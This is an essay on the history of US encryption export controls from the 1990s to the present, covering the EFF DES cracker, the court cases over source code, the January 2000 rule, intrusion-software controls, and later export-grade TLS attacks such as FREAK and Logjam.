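The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group in San Francisco, set out to prove them wrong by building a machine. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) describes an ordinary personal computer controlling about 1,500 custom chips. Each chip tested millions of keys and threw out nearly all the wrong ones, and the computer then checked the few that remained. The budget was about $210,000, including $130,000 for materials. The core team had fewer than ten people, none full-time, and volunteers wrote the software.

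On July 13, 1998, the machine began work on a test message set by RSA's research laboratory. It tested about 88.8 billion keys a second and found the right one after 56 hours. That was faster than the average of 4.5 days its designers expected, because the key turned up after a quarter of the search. In January 1999 the same machine, working with nearly 100,000 personal computers on the internet, won the next contest in 22 hours and 15 minutes (EFF 1999).

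At the speed of EFF's machine, a search of every 64-bit key would have taken less than seven years. Crowell may well have been right about the Cray, but a general-purpose computer is a poor tool for searching keys. Whitfield Diffie saw another reason the machine mattered. He said a huge collaboration over the internet is impossible to hide, so nobody could use one to read real secrets. EFF had shown that a machine in one room could do it quietly. By then DES was in 281 foreign and 466 American products.

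Blaze and colleagues had underestimated the cost of breaking DES, though their conclusion was not too pessimistic. In 1996 they estimated that $300,000 of custom chips would find a DES key in three hours on average. EFF's machine cost about two-thirds as much and took about 36 times as long. That is a large error for an engineer's estimate, but the officials' picture of thousands of computers running for months was much further from what a determined buyer could do.

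### A fixed number in a moving technology

A numerical limit has a practical advantage over an official's judgement, because a company can tell before it designs a product whether it will be allowed to sell it. The National Research Council noted the drawback that companies then build right up to the limit and look for ways to design around it. With encryption, companies mostly stayed at the limit, and products with the longest permitted key became standard.

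A fixed key-length limit also goes out of date, as do compute thresholds for AI. If a key loses one bit's worth of protection every 18 months, a 40-bit key in 1992 gave the same protection as a 44-bit key in 1998. A clause adding two bits every three years would have kept pace, but the rules had no such clause. The industry met with the NSA twice a year, yet the ordinary limit stayed at 40 bits for more than four years.

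Automatic increases would not have been enough. The government went to 56 bits in 1998, twelve more than the improvement in computers called for, and Diffie and Landau still judged it "too little, too late" because users had come to expect 128. The original 40-bit limit had been too low for anyone with secrets to keep. The speed of testing keys also jumped when people changed the kind of machine they used. EFF's cracker tested keys about 107,000 times as fast as Twyman's computer had two and a half years earlier, for about two and a half times the money. That increase in speed was larger than the increase in the number of possible keys from 40 bits to 56.

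A better key-length limit would have had to let the NSA read messages while keeping everyone else out. Blaze and colleagues estimated that in 1995 an agency with $300 million could find a 56-bit key in seconds, while someone with $10,000 would need more than a year. A 56-bit limit would therefore have come close to working against small-time thieves, but a criminal business with $300,000 would have needed only hours to find a key. An eavesdropper could also record a message and decrypt it years later. Blaze and colleagues expected that by 2005 someone with $10,000 would be able to find a 56-bit key in less than a week.

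For that reason they recommended at least 75 bits for information that needed protection in 1996. For secrets that had to last 20 years, they added about 14 bits to allow for faster computers and rounded the total up to 90. Even the $300 million agency would have needed 70 days to break each 75-bit key. A key long enough to protect a company from a well-funded rival was too long for the NSA to break routinely, so no single key length could have satisfied both the agency and the companies.

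## 1991 to 2000: why the controls gave way

Sixteen months after allowing 56-bit exports, the US government stopped using key length as its main test. From January 14, 2000, an American company could sell encryption of any strength to almost any private buyer abroad after a single technical review. Participants in the debate disagree about why officials gave up a policy they had defended for fifty years. The popular explanation is that nobody could have kept the mathematics inside a border, while Diffie and Landau give more weight to commerce and politics.

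### PGP and the printed book

Zimmermann built PGP from well-known encryption methods and gave it keys far longer than the export rules allowed. *Strong Cryptography* (Reinhold 1999), a paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives their length as 128 bits. An unknown person posted the program on the internet, and it spread around the world. Zimmermann had never applied for a licence, so officials could only try to punish him afterwards.

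A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, for more than a year. The case ended in January 1996 without charges or an explanation. Reinhold thought the government could not establish who had sent the program abroad. Diffie and Landau point instead to MIT Press, which had published PGP's source code as a book. It was printed in a typeface that scanners read easily, so a buyer abroad could scan the pages and turn them back into a working program. The government did not challenge the book. At a trial, prosecutors would have had to explain why giving the program away was a crime when a university press could sell the same code. Both explanations may be right.

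PGP made strong encryption available to anyone determined to have it, probably including some of the people whose messages the agencies most wanted to read. Yet the government set the 40-bit limit a year after PGP came out and kept it until the end of 1996. A PGP user had to find the program, learn to use it and persuade friends to do the same, while most people relied on whatever encryption came with their browser.

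### Three lawsuits over source code

The PGP book raised the question of whether the government could require a licence to export code electronically when anyone could export it on paper, and three plaintiffs took that question to court.

Philip Karn, a network engineer acting on his own behalf, asked the State Department in February 1994 whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that includes source code for several strong ciphers. The department said yes within three weeks. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same code, and the department ruled that it was a munition. Its reason, which EFF posted, was that the diskette held each program in a separate file, ready to compile and run. Karn conceded that using the code from the book took more time and effort than using the code on the diskette.

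Karn sued and lost. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia assumed, without deciding, that the code was speech. He reasoned that the government restricted the disk because foreign targets could use it to hide their messages, not because it disliked any idea on it. He therefore applied the fairly lenient test that the Supreme Court had used to uphold a ban on burning draft cards, under which a rule passes if it serves an important government interest and restricts speech no more than it needs to. Karn argued that the control protected nothing, since people abroad could already get the same code. Richey refused to consider this because, in his view, it was an attack on the president's foreign policy judgement. Exporters could not rely on foreign availability at the State Department either.

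As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein noticed that the export rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, which reduce a file to a short fingerprint. He thought this made no sense, and wrote Snuffle, less than four printed pages of source code, to show how easily a programmer could turn a hash function into a cipher. The code he submitted left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself. The State Department still told him that he needed a licence to publish it, and also to publish a set of instructions in English and an academic paper describing the method. The department exempted the paper only after he sued in February 1995.

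Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for him in 1996 and 1997, and on May 6, 1999 an appeals panel agreed by two votes to one. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as economists use graphs. Anyone who must get a licence before publishing such ideas faces a prior restraint. Under Supreme Court precedent, a licensing scheme of this kind has to meet three conditions:

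- Officials must decide within a short, fixed period.
- A court must be able to review a refusal promptly.
- The government must go to court to stop publication, and must prove its case there.

The encryption rules failed because they set no firm deadline for a final decision and allowed no court to review the outcome. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application, but they could refer it to the president, who had no deadline. An appeal inside the department had to end only "within a reasonable time".

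In late 1996 President Clinton moved most encryption from the munitions list to the dual-use list. This helped exporters less than they might have expected. The panel noted that encryption software did not qualify for the usual exceptions for software that was published or already available from foreign sources. Diffie and Landau add that the State Department's licensing staff moved to the Commerce Department along with the work.

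Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, arguing that most people who want encryption source code want to run it, not discuss it. He thought Bernstein might well have a right to publish his own work, but that a few professors' use of code to communicate did not justify striking down the rule for everybody. Fletcher answered that a program's practical use could not remove the protection its author would otherwise have. She also stressed that the ruling was narrow, saying that much software "surely is not" expressive.

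The ruling lasted less than five months. On September 30, 1999, the full court voted to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (Brausch, 2016) reports that the government then changed its rules, and that the court sent the case back to Patel in April 2000 without rehearing it. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. At a hearing in October 2002, the government's lawyer assured Patel that officials did not want researchers to send an email every time they changed an algorithm. She dismissed the case in 2003 but wrote that Bernstein could return if he faced a "concrete threat of enforcement" (*The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, 2003).

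In *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, Bernstein (2003) counted four rulings in his favour. None of them stopped the government for long. Within weeks of losing on the munitions rules, it was applying the Commerce Department's rules instead. Judge Patel then ordered it to stop enforcing those, but her injunction was on hold throughout the appeal, according to the chronology on Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to.

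Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio and wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In July 1997 the Commerce Department ruled that four of his five programs were subject to export controls. He could export a printed textbook chapter that contained encryption code, but might need a licence for an electronic copy.

A district judge ruled against Junger in 1998. In April 2000, three Sixth Circuit judges reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley*. They compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. They held that a program's practical use does not stop it from being speech, though a court should consider that use when it weighs the government's reasons for a restriction. National security could outweigh the right to publish, but the government would have to show that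 the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it. The judges sent the case back for the lower court to consider Junger's claims under the new export rules.

| Case | What the plaintiff wanted to export | Main ruling | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karn | A diskette of code already printed in a book | 1996: control upheld, on the assumption that code is speech | Dropped as moot in 2000 |
| Bernstein | Source code for Snuffle | 1999: licensing rules unconstitutional; opinion withdrawn | Dismissed in 2003 with no final ruling |
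| Junger | Programs for a course website | 2000: source code is protected speech | Sent back for review under the 2000 rules |

Karn (2000) wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case* that two appeals courts had held source code to be protected speech. Only the Junger ruling still stood, and it bound federal courts in just four states. It did not decide whether the government could require a licence to post encryption code, and the Supreme Court never took up the question. The three cases also did not settle whether object code, which people rarely read, is protected speech. That question matters for any argument that model weights are speech.

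Diffie and Landau believe the government still feared that the lawsuits would lead the Supreme Court to strike down the controls on source code altogether, and that it was glad to see the Bernstein case go away. Karn let his own case go because the new rules gave him, "for all practical purposes", everything he wanted.

### Software without a single maker

Export licensing works best when one company makes a finished product, because officials can then refuse that company a license. In the mid-1990s, some businesses began to rely on open-source programs, whose source code anyone may read and change. Volunteers around the world wrote many of these programs. Diffie and Landau argue that the shift to open source undermined a policy designed for packaged products from identifiable manufacturers.

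Published source code also weakened American companies' precaution of leaving encryption out of the products they sent abroad. Foreign customers could do little about the missing encryption in a closed product, but a foreign programmer with the source code could add it. When Netscape published the source code of its browser in 1998, it removed the encryption first, and programmers in Australia quickly put strong encryption back. Reinhold included the group's website in his list of places to find strong encryption.

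The government had always claimed the power to license exports of information, but had mostly used it on material with few readers, such as aircraft maintenance manuals. Open-source programs, by contrast, were on public websites. Diffie and Landau write that the legal basis for requiring licences was doubtful and that compliance was low.

Open source probably affected the content of the new rules more than their timing. Businesses were only beginning to adopt it when the controls gave way, but the January 2000 rule mentions the open-source approach by name and treats it separately.

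### Sales, online shopping and the government's own computers

Foreign companies already sold hundreds of encryption products, and American companies feared losing customers to them. Reinhold cites an estimate by the Economic Strategy Institute, a research group in Washington, that the controls would cost the US economy between $37 billion and $96 billion over five years. The range is wide, and nobody can check a forecast of lost sales. But companies did not need an exact figure to lobby. A buyer who chose a European server for its stronger encryption might also buy the computers and software that went with it.

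The internet added customers who needed encryption themselves. Weak ciphers had mostly harmed people with secrets, but online shopping made them a worry for anyone who typed in a credit card number. The order in which the government relaxed the rules reflects this. In September 1998 it announced it would allow encryption exports of any strength to most foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and to banks, insurers, health care companies and online merchants in 42 countries. Reinhold complained that this did nothing for email or telephone calls, which made up most communications. If officials had simply concluded that they could not contain encryption, they would have had no reason to approve it for online merchants but not for email programs.

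The government was also a big software customer. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial products, but Diffie and Landau argue that companies would not build strong security into those products while they could not export it. Reinhold blames the controls for poor security at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, which had recently shut down its classified network. Its computers ran commercial operating systems, which lacked the encryption-based tools that would have limited what an insider could copy. Reinhold does not show that companies would have built those tools under looser export rules, and American buyers had shown little willingness to pay extra for security.

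### Congress and the 2000 election

In 1996 the National Research Council finished the study of encryption policy that Congress had requested. It concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages, and recommended that companies be able to export DES products easily, which the administration took two years to allow. Opponents of the controls had expected the study's panel to support the administration, because thirteen of its sixteen members had security clearances, many had worked in government, and the chairman, Kenneth Dam, had been a senior State Department official under President Reagan.

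The same year, members of Congress began introducing bills to limit the president's discretion over encryption exports. Later versions were called SAFE, for Security and Freedom through Encryption. President Clinton promised a veto, and the bills never had nearly enough votes to override one. But support grew, and in 1999 a SAFE bill passed all five House committees with jurisdiction over it and was headed for a full House vote.

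On September 16, 1999, before that vote, the administration announced that it would rewrite the regulations to similar effect. This bound it less than a new law would have, because the executive branch could tighten its own regulations again without Congress. Vice President Al Gore made the announcement. He was running for president and wanted the support of Silicon Valley, where the controls were unpopular. The timing makes it plausible that the election decided the matter, but Diffie and Landau mention the election only in a footnote and offer no direct evidence that it did.

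The controls had also lost some of their defenders inside the government. In the 1990s officials increasingly justified them by talking about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, because they could hardly explain in public that most American interception targeted other countries, many of them friendly. The policy therefore had to meet the needs of the police, who need access to one suspect's messages under a court order. Key escrow could provide that, but it offered little to intelligence agencies, which need to sift traffic in bulk. Diffie and Landau say the intelligence agencies argued less strongly for the controls as the proposals moved towards the needs of the police. In *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, they write that the NSA approved both of the relaxations in 2000.

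### Europe after Echelon

American controls depended on allies' cooperation, and alliances changed after the Cold War. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM in the mid-1990s. Its 33 members, including former Soviet bloc countries, agreed on common lists of arms and dual-use goods, but each country decided for itself what to license.

In December 1998 the Clinton administration persuaded the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to exempt mass-market encryption with keys of up to 64 bits from export controls, which implied that they would control anything stronger. Sweden reportedly agreed only after a threat of trade sanctions. Diffie and Landau call the deal a coup, but it was fragile because members did not have to enforce it strictly. Reinhold notes that Finland, Ireland, Canada and Germany announced support for liberal export rules, while Israel and South Africa, which also exported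 encryption, were not members.

In April 1999 the journalist Duncan Campbell described Echelon, a surveillance network run by the United States, Britain and other English-speaking allies, in a report for the European Parliament. The network targeted major commercial communication channels, particularly satellites, and many Europeans concluded that its purpose was to steal business secrets. The US government denied passing secret intelligence to American companies, though it said it used intelligence to help them counter bribery by foreign competitors. In March 2000 James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, acknowledged that commercial spying was part of the network's purpose.

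After that, it was hard for the United States to ask Europeans to accept weaker encryption. According to Diffie and Landau, countries as different as Denmark, which had no controls, and France, which had strict ones, now agreed that they had to protect their communications from American intelligence. This account probably overstates Echelon's effect, because France had begun to loosen its domestic limits in early 1999, before Campbell's report, and Germany was already leaning towards free use.

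In June 2000 the European Council of Ministers announced the end of encryption export controls within the European Union and for trade with close partners such as Japan and the United States. The Clinton administration followed on July 17, removing the licence requirement for exports to the EU's fifteen members and the other partners. Companies still had to submit products for review but could ship them without waiting for the result.

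### Which causes fit the dates

Reinhold made the popular argument that encryption was so widespread it was "impossible to stop". He wrote that any government or drug cartel without it had not bothered to get it. He was largely right about determined users, but availability does not explain why the controls ended when they did, because the design of DES and the ideas behind public-key encryption had been public since the 1970s and PGP had been on the internet since 1991.

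| Date | Event | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | PGP spreads abroad | Kept tight controls |
| 1992 | Levine's bill in Congress | Agreed to easy export at 40 bits |
| January 1996 | Zimmermann case ends | Kept the 40-bit limit |
| December 1996 | Patel strikes down the munitions rules | Applied new Commerce Department rules, already planned |
| July 1998 | EFF's machine breaks DES | Freed 56-bit exports in September |
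| May 1999 | Appeals panel rules for Bernstein | Asked for a rehearing |
| 1999 | SAFE bill clears five committees | Promised in September to drop the key-length limits |
| June 2000 | EU ends most of its controls | Matched the change in July |

Commercial and political pressure explains the timing of the changes better than the court cases do. The government moved furthest when Congress was about to act or foreign competitors were about to gain an advantage. The best evidence is from 1992 and 1999, when officials loosened the rules while a bill was moving through Congress, and from July 2000, when they copied the Europeans within weeks. The panel's ruling came four months before Gore's announcement and may have added to the pressure, but the government was still fighting the case in September 1999.

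Diffie and Landau had a stake in the issue. They worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company with an interest in exporting, and Diffie had helped invent public-key encryption. They still name the internet as the most conspicuous cause, because it created a demand for encryption and made information harder to control. Free copying of software weakened the argument for the controls, since a congressman could reasonably ask what they achieved if a foreign criminal could download PGP, though few would have asked without the companies and their customers.

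Free copying may also explain why the controls did not return. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new restrictions on encryption. Neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress supported him, and he dropped the idea within weeks. There was no evidence that encryption had contributed to the failure to prevent the attacks. By then strong encryption was also becoming part of ordinary products around the world.

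### The rule of January 14, 2000

The new rule replaced a single criterion, key length, with several criteria based on the product and the buyer. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), a company's obligations depended mainly on whether its product counted as retail. The Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, is now called BIS.

A retail product had to reach the public in at least one of three ways: through shops independent of the manufacturer, as a product designed for individual consumers, or through large-volume sales by mail, telephone or internet. It also had to meet all of these conditions:

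- Users could not easily change the encryption.
- Customers did not need substantial help to install or use it. Calls to a help desk did not count.
- The maker had not customised the encryption for a particular customer.
- It was not network infrastructure, such as a high-end router built to carry large volumes of traffic.

General-purpose operating systems qualified, as did small-office routers and encryption programs that people could download free.

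| What the exporter sends | To a private buyer | To a foreign government |
|---|---|---|
| Retail product | No licence after review | No licence after review |
| Other products, including high-end network equipment | No licence after review | Licence |
| Published source code, no royalty on products built from it | Notice only | Notice only |

Under the rule, nobody could knowingly send any of these to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria.

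Each product went through review once. The company sent the Bureau a technical description, and if it heard nothing within 30 days of a complete request, it could ship to private buyers. Under the old rules, an official could block a sale by doing nothing. The Bureau could still pause the 30-day period if the company had not supplied information it asked for, or if the review was not "proceeding in an appropriate fashion". Diffie and Landau thought this wording vague enough for officials to use unfairly. A company that had already passed a review could lengthen a product's keys by sending a letter certifying that nothing else had changed.

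In 2000, a small company that wanted to sell an encrypted email program online to anyone had to submit it to the Bureau and wait a month. It could then sell the program in nearly every country, even to a foreign ministry, but it needed a licence to supply the ministry with a special version that had its own encryption. Volunteers who posted the source code of a similar program, and charged no royalty on products built from it, only had to tell the Bureau where to find the code by the time they posted it, which the Bureau estimated would take five minutes. They did not have to check who downloaded the code, and posting it did not make them responsible if someone in Iran did.

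The Bureau treated governments and large networks more strictly because they mattered most to the NSA. Diffie and Landau note that American intelligence mainly targets national communication systems. An encrypting switch at a telephone company can protect everyone's calls at once, while a strong email program protects only the messages of the people who install it. Such equipment also has few makers and needs a lot of support, so it is easier to control through licensing than a free program. The line between private and government buyers was less clear in practice, since many countries had partly state-owned telephone companies. An internet provider could use any product to serve the public, but needed a licence to use a non-retail one for services specific to a government, such as a private network for a ministry.

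The rule also made hiring easier. Foreign employees of American computer companies no longer needed an export licence to work on encryption in the United States, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000).

Diffie and Landau considered the rule a clever compromise but objected to the notice it required for source code. They thought the notice might still be an unconstitutional prior restraint, and they saw little purpose in it because the intelligence agencies presumably watched the web anyway.

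### The rules today

Encryption remains on the dual-use list, and much of the structure from 2000 survives. Most companies now classify their own products under the rules. They must still submit some items, including high-end network equipment and unpublished source code, for review and wait 30 days. Many sales of the most sensitive items to governments outside a list of friendly countries need a licence, and the embargoes still apply.

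In March 2021 BIS eased the rules again. Since then, people who publish encryption source code have had to send an email notice only if it uses "non-standard cryptography", although some official guidance still describes the notice as a general duty. The term covers secret or proprietary methods that no recognised standards body has approved and nobody has published. The change also let makers of mass-market encryption chips and similar components classify most of them without waiting for a review.

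### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members tried to apply the same kind of control to hacking tools. Companies such as Hacking Team in Italy had sold governments software for breaking into phones and computers, and researchers had found such software on the devices of activists and journalists.

The members defined "intrusion software" as software that avoids detection or defeats a device's protections, and either takes or changes data or makes the device run instructions from outside. They controlled the systems that create, deliver and command intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

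Security researchers objected because they do much the same work as attackers. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes a small program that exploits it, and that program can fit the definition. Explaining the technique to a software maker in another country could then count as exporting controlled technology. BIS proposed an American version in May 2015 and received more than 250 comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences.

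BIS withdrew the proposal, and the United States renegotiated with the other members. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. BIS published a new rule in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. The rule allows most cybersecurity exports without a licence but is stricter about government buyers in countries that the United States distrusts.

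Europe had moved faster, applying its controls from the end of 2014. In 2016 Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export permit, so the company had to seek approval for individual sales outside the EU.

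## What the controls achieved and what they cost

The controls partly achieved their two aims, which were to delay the spread of strong encryption and influence commercial products. It is harder to say whether the delay justified the harm to the people and companies who had to use weaker products.

### The 1996 finding

The National Research Council published the most careful public assessment of the controls in 1996, after hearing from both the agencies and the companies. It found that the controls had slowed the use of encryption around the world by more than a trivial amount. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, and the controls clearly limited their foreign sales of products with encryption. Foreign companies could have taken those sales, but very few offered ordinary programs, such as email or word processors, with encryption built in. They also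 could not match the marketing and distribution of the big American software companies.

The controls had no effect on major powers, which had their own ciphers, and some foreign targets already used encryption that nobody could break in practice. The Council expected organisations with plenty of money and a lot at stake to develop their own encryption. The controls therefore had the most effect on small companies and poorer governments, which had to buy what was on the market.

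It was also unclear how much of the delay the controls had caused. Their supporters pointed out that a large part of the world's intercepted traffic was unencrypted, but Americans, who could legally buy any encryption they liked, seldom used it either. The Council thought that indifference to security and the controls had probably both played a part, and it did not try to estimate how much each had contributed. The comparison with Americans does not settle the question, because the export rules had weakened the products that Americans could get most easily, so the controls may have caused some of the American indifference.

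### Counting foreign products

Critics argued that the controls were pointless because foreigners could buy encryption elsewhere. Their main evidence was a survey by Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, which had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by the end of March 1996. That total included American products, and the company knew most of the products only from brochures. When it briefed the Council, it had obtained fewer than a tenth of the 800 or so products then on its list.

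The Council found weaknesses just by reading some of the foreign brochures and manuals. One British manual advised users to choose keys of at least six characters, but the product accepted only letters and digits and ignored capitalization. A six-character key therefore had about 2.2 billion possible values, about 500 times fewer than the 40-bit keys that American companies could easily export. Another manual suggested "billbum" as a key for a user called Bill. American products were not clearly better. A magazine reviewer with no training in cryptography took less than two hours to open protected files from four of eight popular American programs.

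In January 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA published their own study, which found no foreign manufacturer of general-purpose software with encryption. The NSA had an interest in that result, but the finding is compatible with the survey, because a foreign company could sell a specialised encryption program even if nobody abroad sold a word processor that encrypted its files.

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), the last count before the controls ended, found 805 foreign products from 35 countries, up from 656 products and 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than DES. The research had funding from Americans for Computer Privacy, which lobbied against the controls. The team found most of the new products by searching the web, and some of the growth probably came from better searching. Mexico's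 total, for example, rose from one to six because the team discovered five products from a single company. The team also concentrated on adding new products, so its list may have included old ones that were no longer on sale.

Wolfe, in *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, called the controls "futile" because strong products were readily available overseas. The surveys support him on availability. By 1999 a determined buyer in most rich countries could have found strong encryption without an American supplier. However, the controls were meant to limit use, and none of the surveys counted users.

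### From availability to use

The Council used PGP to explain the difference. Two copies of a good encryption program abroad posed no plausible threat to American intelligence, but 20 million copies might, because the NSA sorted messages in bulk.

Probably hundreds of thousands of people had the skill to download encryption software in 1996, but a separate program was less convenient than built-in encryption. Large companies, whose purchases drove the market, were unlikely to rely on free software without an established seller. Encryption also becomes more useful as more people adopt it, and such products tend to spread slowly at first and then very fast. Marketing data for Lotus Notes, an office program with built-in encryption, showed that once about 200 people in a company used it, demand usually grew rapidly until the whole company had it.

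Controls on widely sold American software could therefore limit the use of strong encryption even while hundreds of foreign products were on sale. That could be valuable to the NSA, but the controls did little to keep strong encryption from the terrorists and drug dealers officials mentioned in public, who had reason to seek it out.

The gap in the market also attracted competitors. Hoffman and colleagues quote a government advisory committee on Brokat, a German company founded in 1994. Brokat sold internet banking software with stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers, and by 1998 it had half of the European market. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, so American companies lost much more than encryption sales. Baltimore Technologies, based in Ireland and Britain, sold a program that sent an export browser's traffic through its own 128-bit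 encryption. The delay was probably shortest for customers like banks, which cared about security and could pay for it.

### Influence over products

The government had more obvious success in influencing what American companies made. Companies often discussed a product with the NSA before applying for a licence, and many told the Council that they never applied because officials had warned them they would fail. Officials could then truthfully report that they approved nearly all applications. The controls also covered products with no encryption if they had a "socket" where customers could plug in their own. The Council also concluded that the controls had held back the development of common encryption standards.

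Companies had legal ways around the export controls. An American firm could sell the source code of a program without encryption to a friendly foreign firm, which could add encryption and resell the program from a country with weaker rules. RSA Data Security announced a partnership with the Chinese government to pay Chinese scientists to develop new encryption software.

The government's influence also depended on American companies winning the sales. Officials sometimes saw the source code of American products during reviews, but foreign manufacturers had little reason to show them anything. Customers who switched to foreign suppliers were using products that American officials understood less well and could not change. The Council saw this as a risk to national security.

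### What users lost

Besides leaving many Americans with 40-bit browsers, the controls led some developers to remove security features altogether. Kerberos, a program that checks the identity of people logging in to a network, contained a small amount of code for encrypting data. To avoid breaking the export rules, most of the sites that distributed it removed all of its cryptographic code, including the part that the identity checks needed. A version that only checked identities might have qualified for the authentication exemption, but as far as the Council knew, nobody had asked for a formal ruling. One company removed every cryptographic feature from a product, including exempt ones, because it expected trouble with the licence.

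These losses came from uncertainty about licensing as well as from the limit itself. Small firms without export lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out. One large supplier avoided dividing its software into separate modules, a common engineering practice, because it feared officials would see a place where stronger encryption could be inserted.

The controls also hurt American businesses abroad. Intruders broke into a multinational company's customer support office in China and apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encryption would have limited the damage, but a Chinese company owned the site, so the favourable treatment that American-controlled firms usually received under the export rules did not easily apply.

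### Lost sales

Industry groups tried to put a price on the controls. Their estimates differ enormously, partly because they measured different things:

| Source of the estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association, quoting a survey | $160 million | Known losses in 1993 |
| Business Software Alliance, 1993 | $6–9 billion | Revenue "at risk" |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | $3–6 billion | Possible exposure in 2000 on encryption products |
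| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | $30–60 billion | Possible exposure in 2000 on computer systems sold with them |
| Economic Strategy Institute, 1998 | Up to $96 billion | Losses over five years |

The larger figures were repeated without their qualifications. The Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of 13 large companies including IBM and AT&T, had estimated a range for what its industry might lose in a future year. DRG (1996), *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion*, passed on to a mailing list a newspaper brief whose headline presented the top of that range as a current loss. The $60 billion was 30 percent of all the American computer system sales the group expected.

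The Council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. It settled on a minimum of a few hundred million dollars a year, which it considered significant but not enough to decide the policy. The estimate was difficult partly because lost sales are hard to identify. A foreign buyer may not invite an American bid because of the export rules or because the American product costs too much, and need not give a reason. Individual cases are more convincing. One company told the Software Publishers Association that it had lost a third of its revenue because it could not sell DES products to a foreign firm. An American bank wanted encryption for its branch in China, but the State Department delayed the export because of China's human rights record. A Swiss firm won the contract, so the delay did not keep encryption out of China.

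Even accurate figures for lost exports would overstate the harm to the economy, because the workers and money involved can usually produce something else. The Congressional Research Service put the loss from American export controls of every kind at between $500 million and $14 billion a year, not counting any effect on long-term growth. The Economic Strategy Institute's upper figure is about $19 billion a year for encryption alone, which is probably too high unless the controls did a lot of damage to growth. The institute also estimated that key escrow would have raised the five-year total to $140 billion, or almost $9 billion more each year (McCullagh, 1998, *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*). That estimate also seems doubtful, because the Congressional Budget Office had put escrow's cost to consumers at between $200 million and $2 billion a year.

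### Export-grade encryption in 2015 and 2016

Some of the clearest evidence of harm appeared fifteen years after the controls ended. When a browser opens a secure connection, it sends the website a list of the encryption methods it can use, and the site picks one. In the 1990s the standard for these connections, now called TLS, included export-grade methods so that exported software could connect. Browsers later stopped offering them, but many servers still accepted them. This seemed harmless until researchers published three attacks within a year, each exploiting a different part of the encryption that the export rules had weakened.

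The first, FREAK, exploited the 512-bit limit on public keys. The attacker needed a position between the browser and the website, such as control of a wireless network, and then proceeded in four steps:

1. The attacker altered the browser's opening message so that it asked for export-grade encryption.
2. The website replied with a temporary 512-bit RSA key.
3. The browser accepted the weak key, although it had asked for strong encryption. CERT Coordination Center's *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade RSA keys (FREAK attack)* (2015) identifies this as a fault in several widely used programs.
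4. The attacker factored the key, which means finding the two prime numbers whose product it contains. With those, as *Attack of the week* (2015), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains, the attacker could read the connection and insert anything into it.

Factoring a 512-bit key had become a matter of hours and could cost as little as $100, according to the security publisher Feisty Duck. Some servers kept their "temporary" keys for a very long time, so breaking one key exposed many connections. Vulnerable browsers included Safari, Internet Explorer and Chrome on Android phones. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that 36.7 percent of servers with certificates that browsers trusted would accept export-grade RSA keys on March 3, 2015. A week later the share had dropped to 6.5 percent, but the websites of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange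 Commission were still vulnerable.

That May, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) published Logjam, an attack on the Diffie–Hellman method, which lets two computers agree on a shared key in public. The computers use a large prime number *p* and a second number *g*. One picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder of *g*ᵃ divided by *p*. The other does the same with a secret number *b*. Each can then calculate the shared key, but an eavesdropper first has to work out *a* or *b*, which is extremely slow when *p* is large. Export-grade versions limited *p* to 512 bits.

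An attacker could again make the server choose the export-grade version. The server signed its reply to prove it was genuine, but the signature did not cover the name of the method. The attacker could therefore relabel the reply as ordinary Diffie–Hellman, and the browser would accept the weak prime. The flaw was in the standard itself, so it affected every major browser.

Breaking the exchange took little computing per connection because so many servers used the same prime. Most of the work depends only on the prime, so it needs doing only once for each one. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2019) reports that this took the researchers a week per prime, using idle time on 2,000 to 3,000 processor cores for much of the work. They could then break a connection in about 70 seconds. Among the million most popular sites, 82 percent of the vulnerable ones used one prime that came built into the Apache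 web server.

One vulnerable server supplied code to the online voting system that New South Wales, Australia, used in its 2015 state election. *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) concluded that the flaw, still secret at the time, would have let the researchers attack any voter's session.

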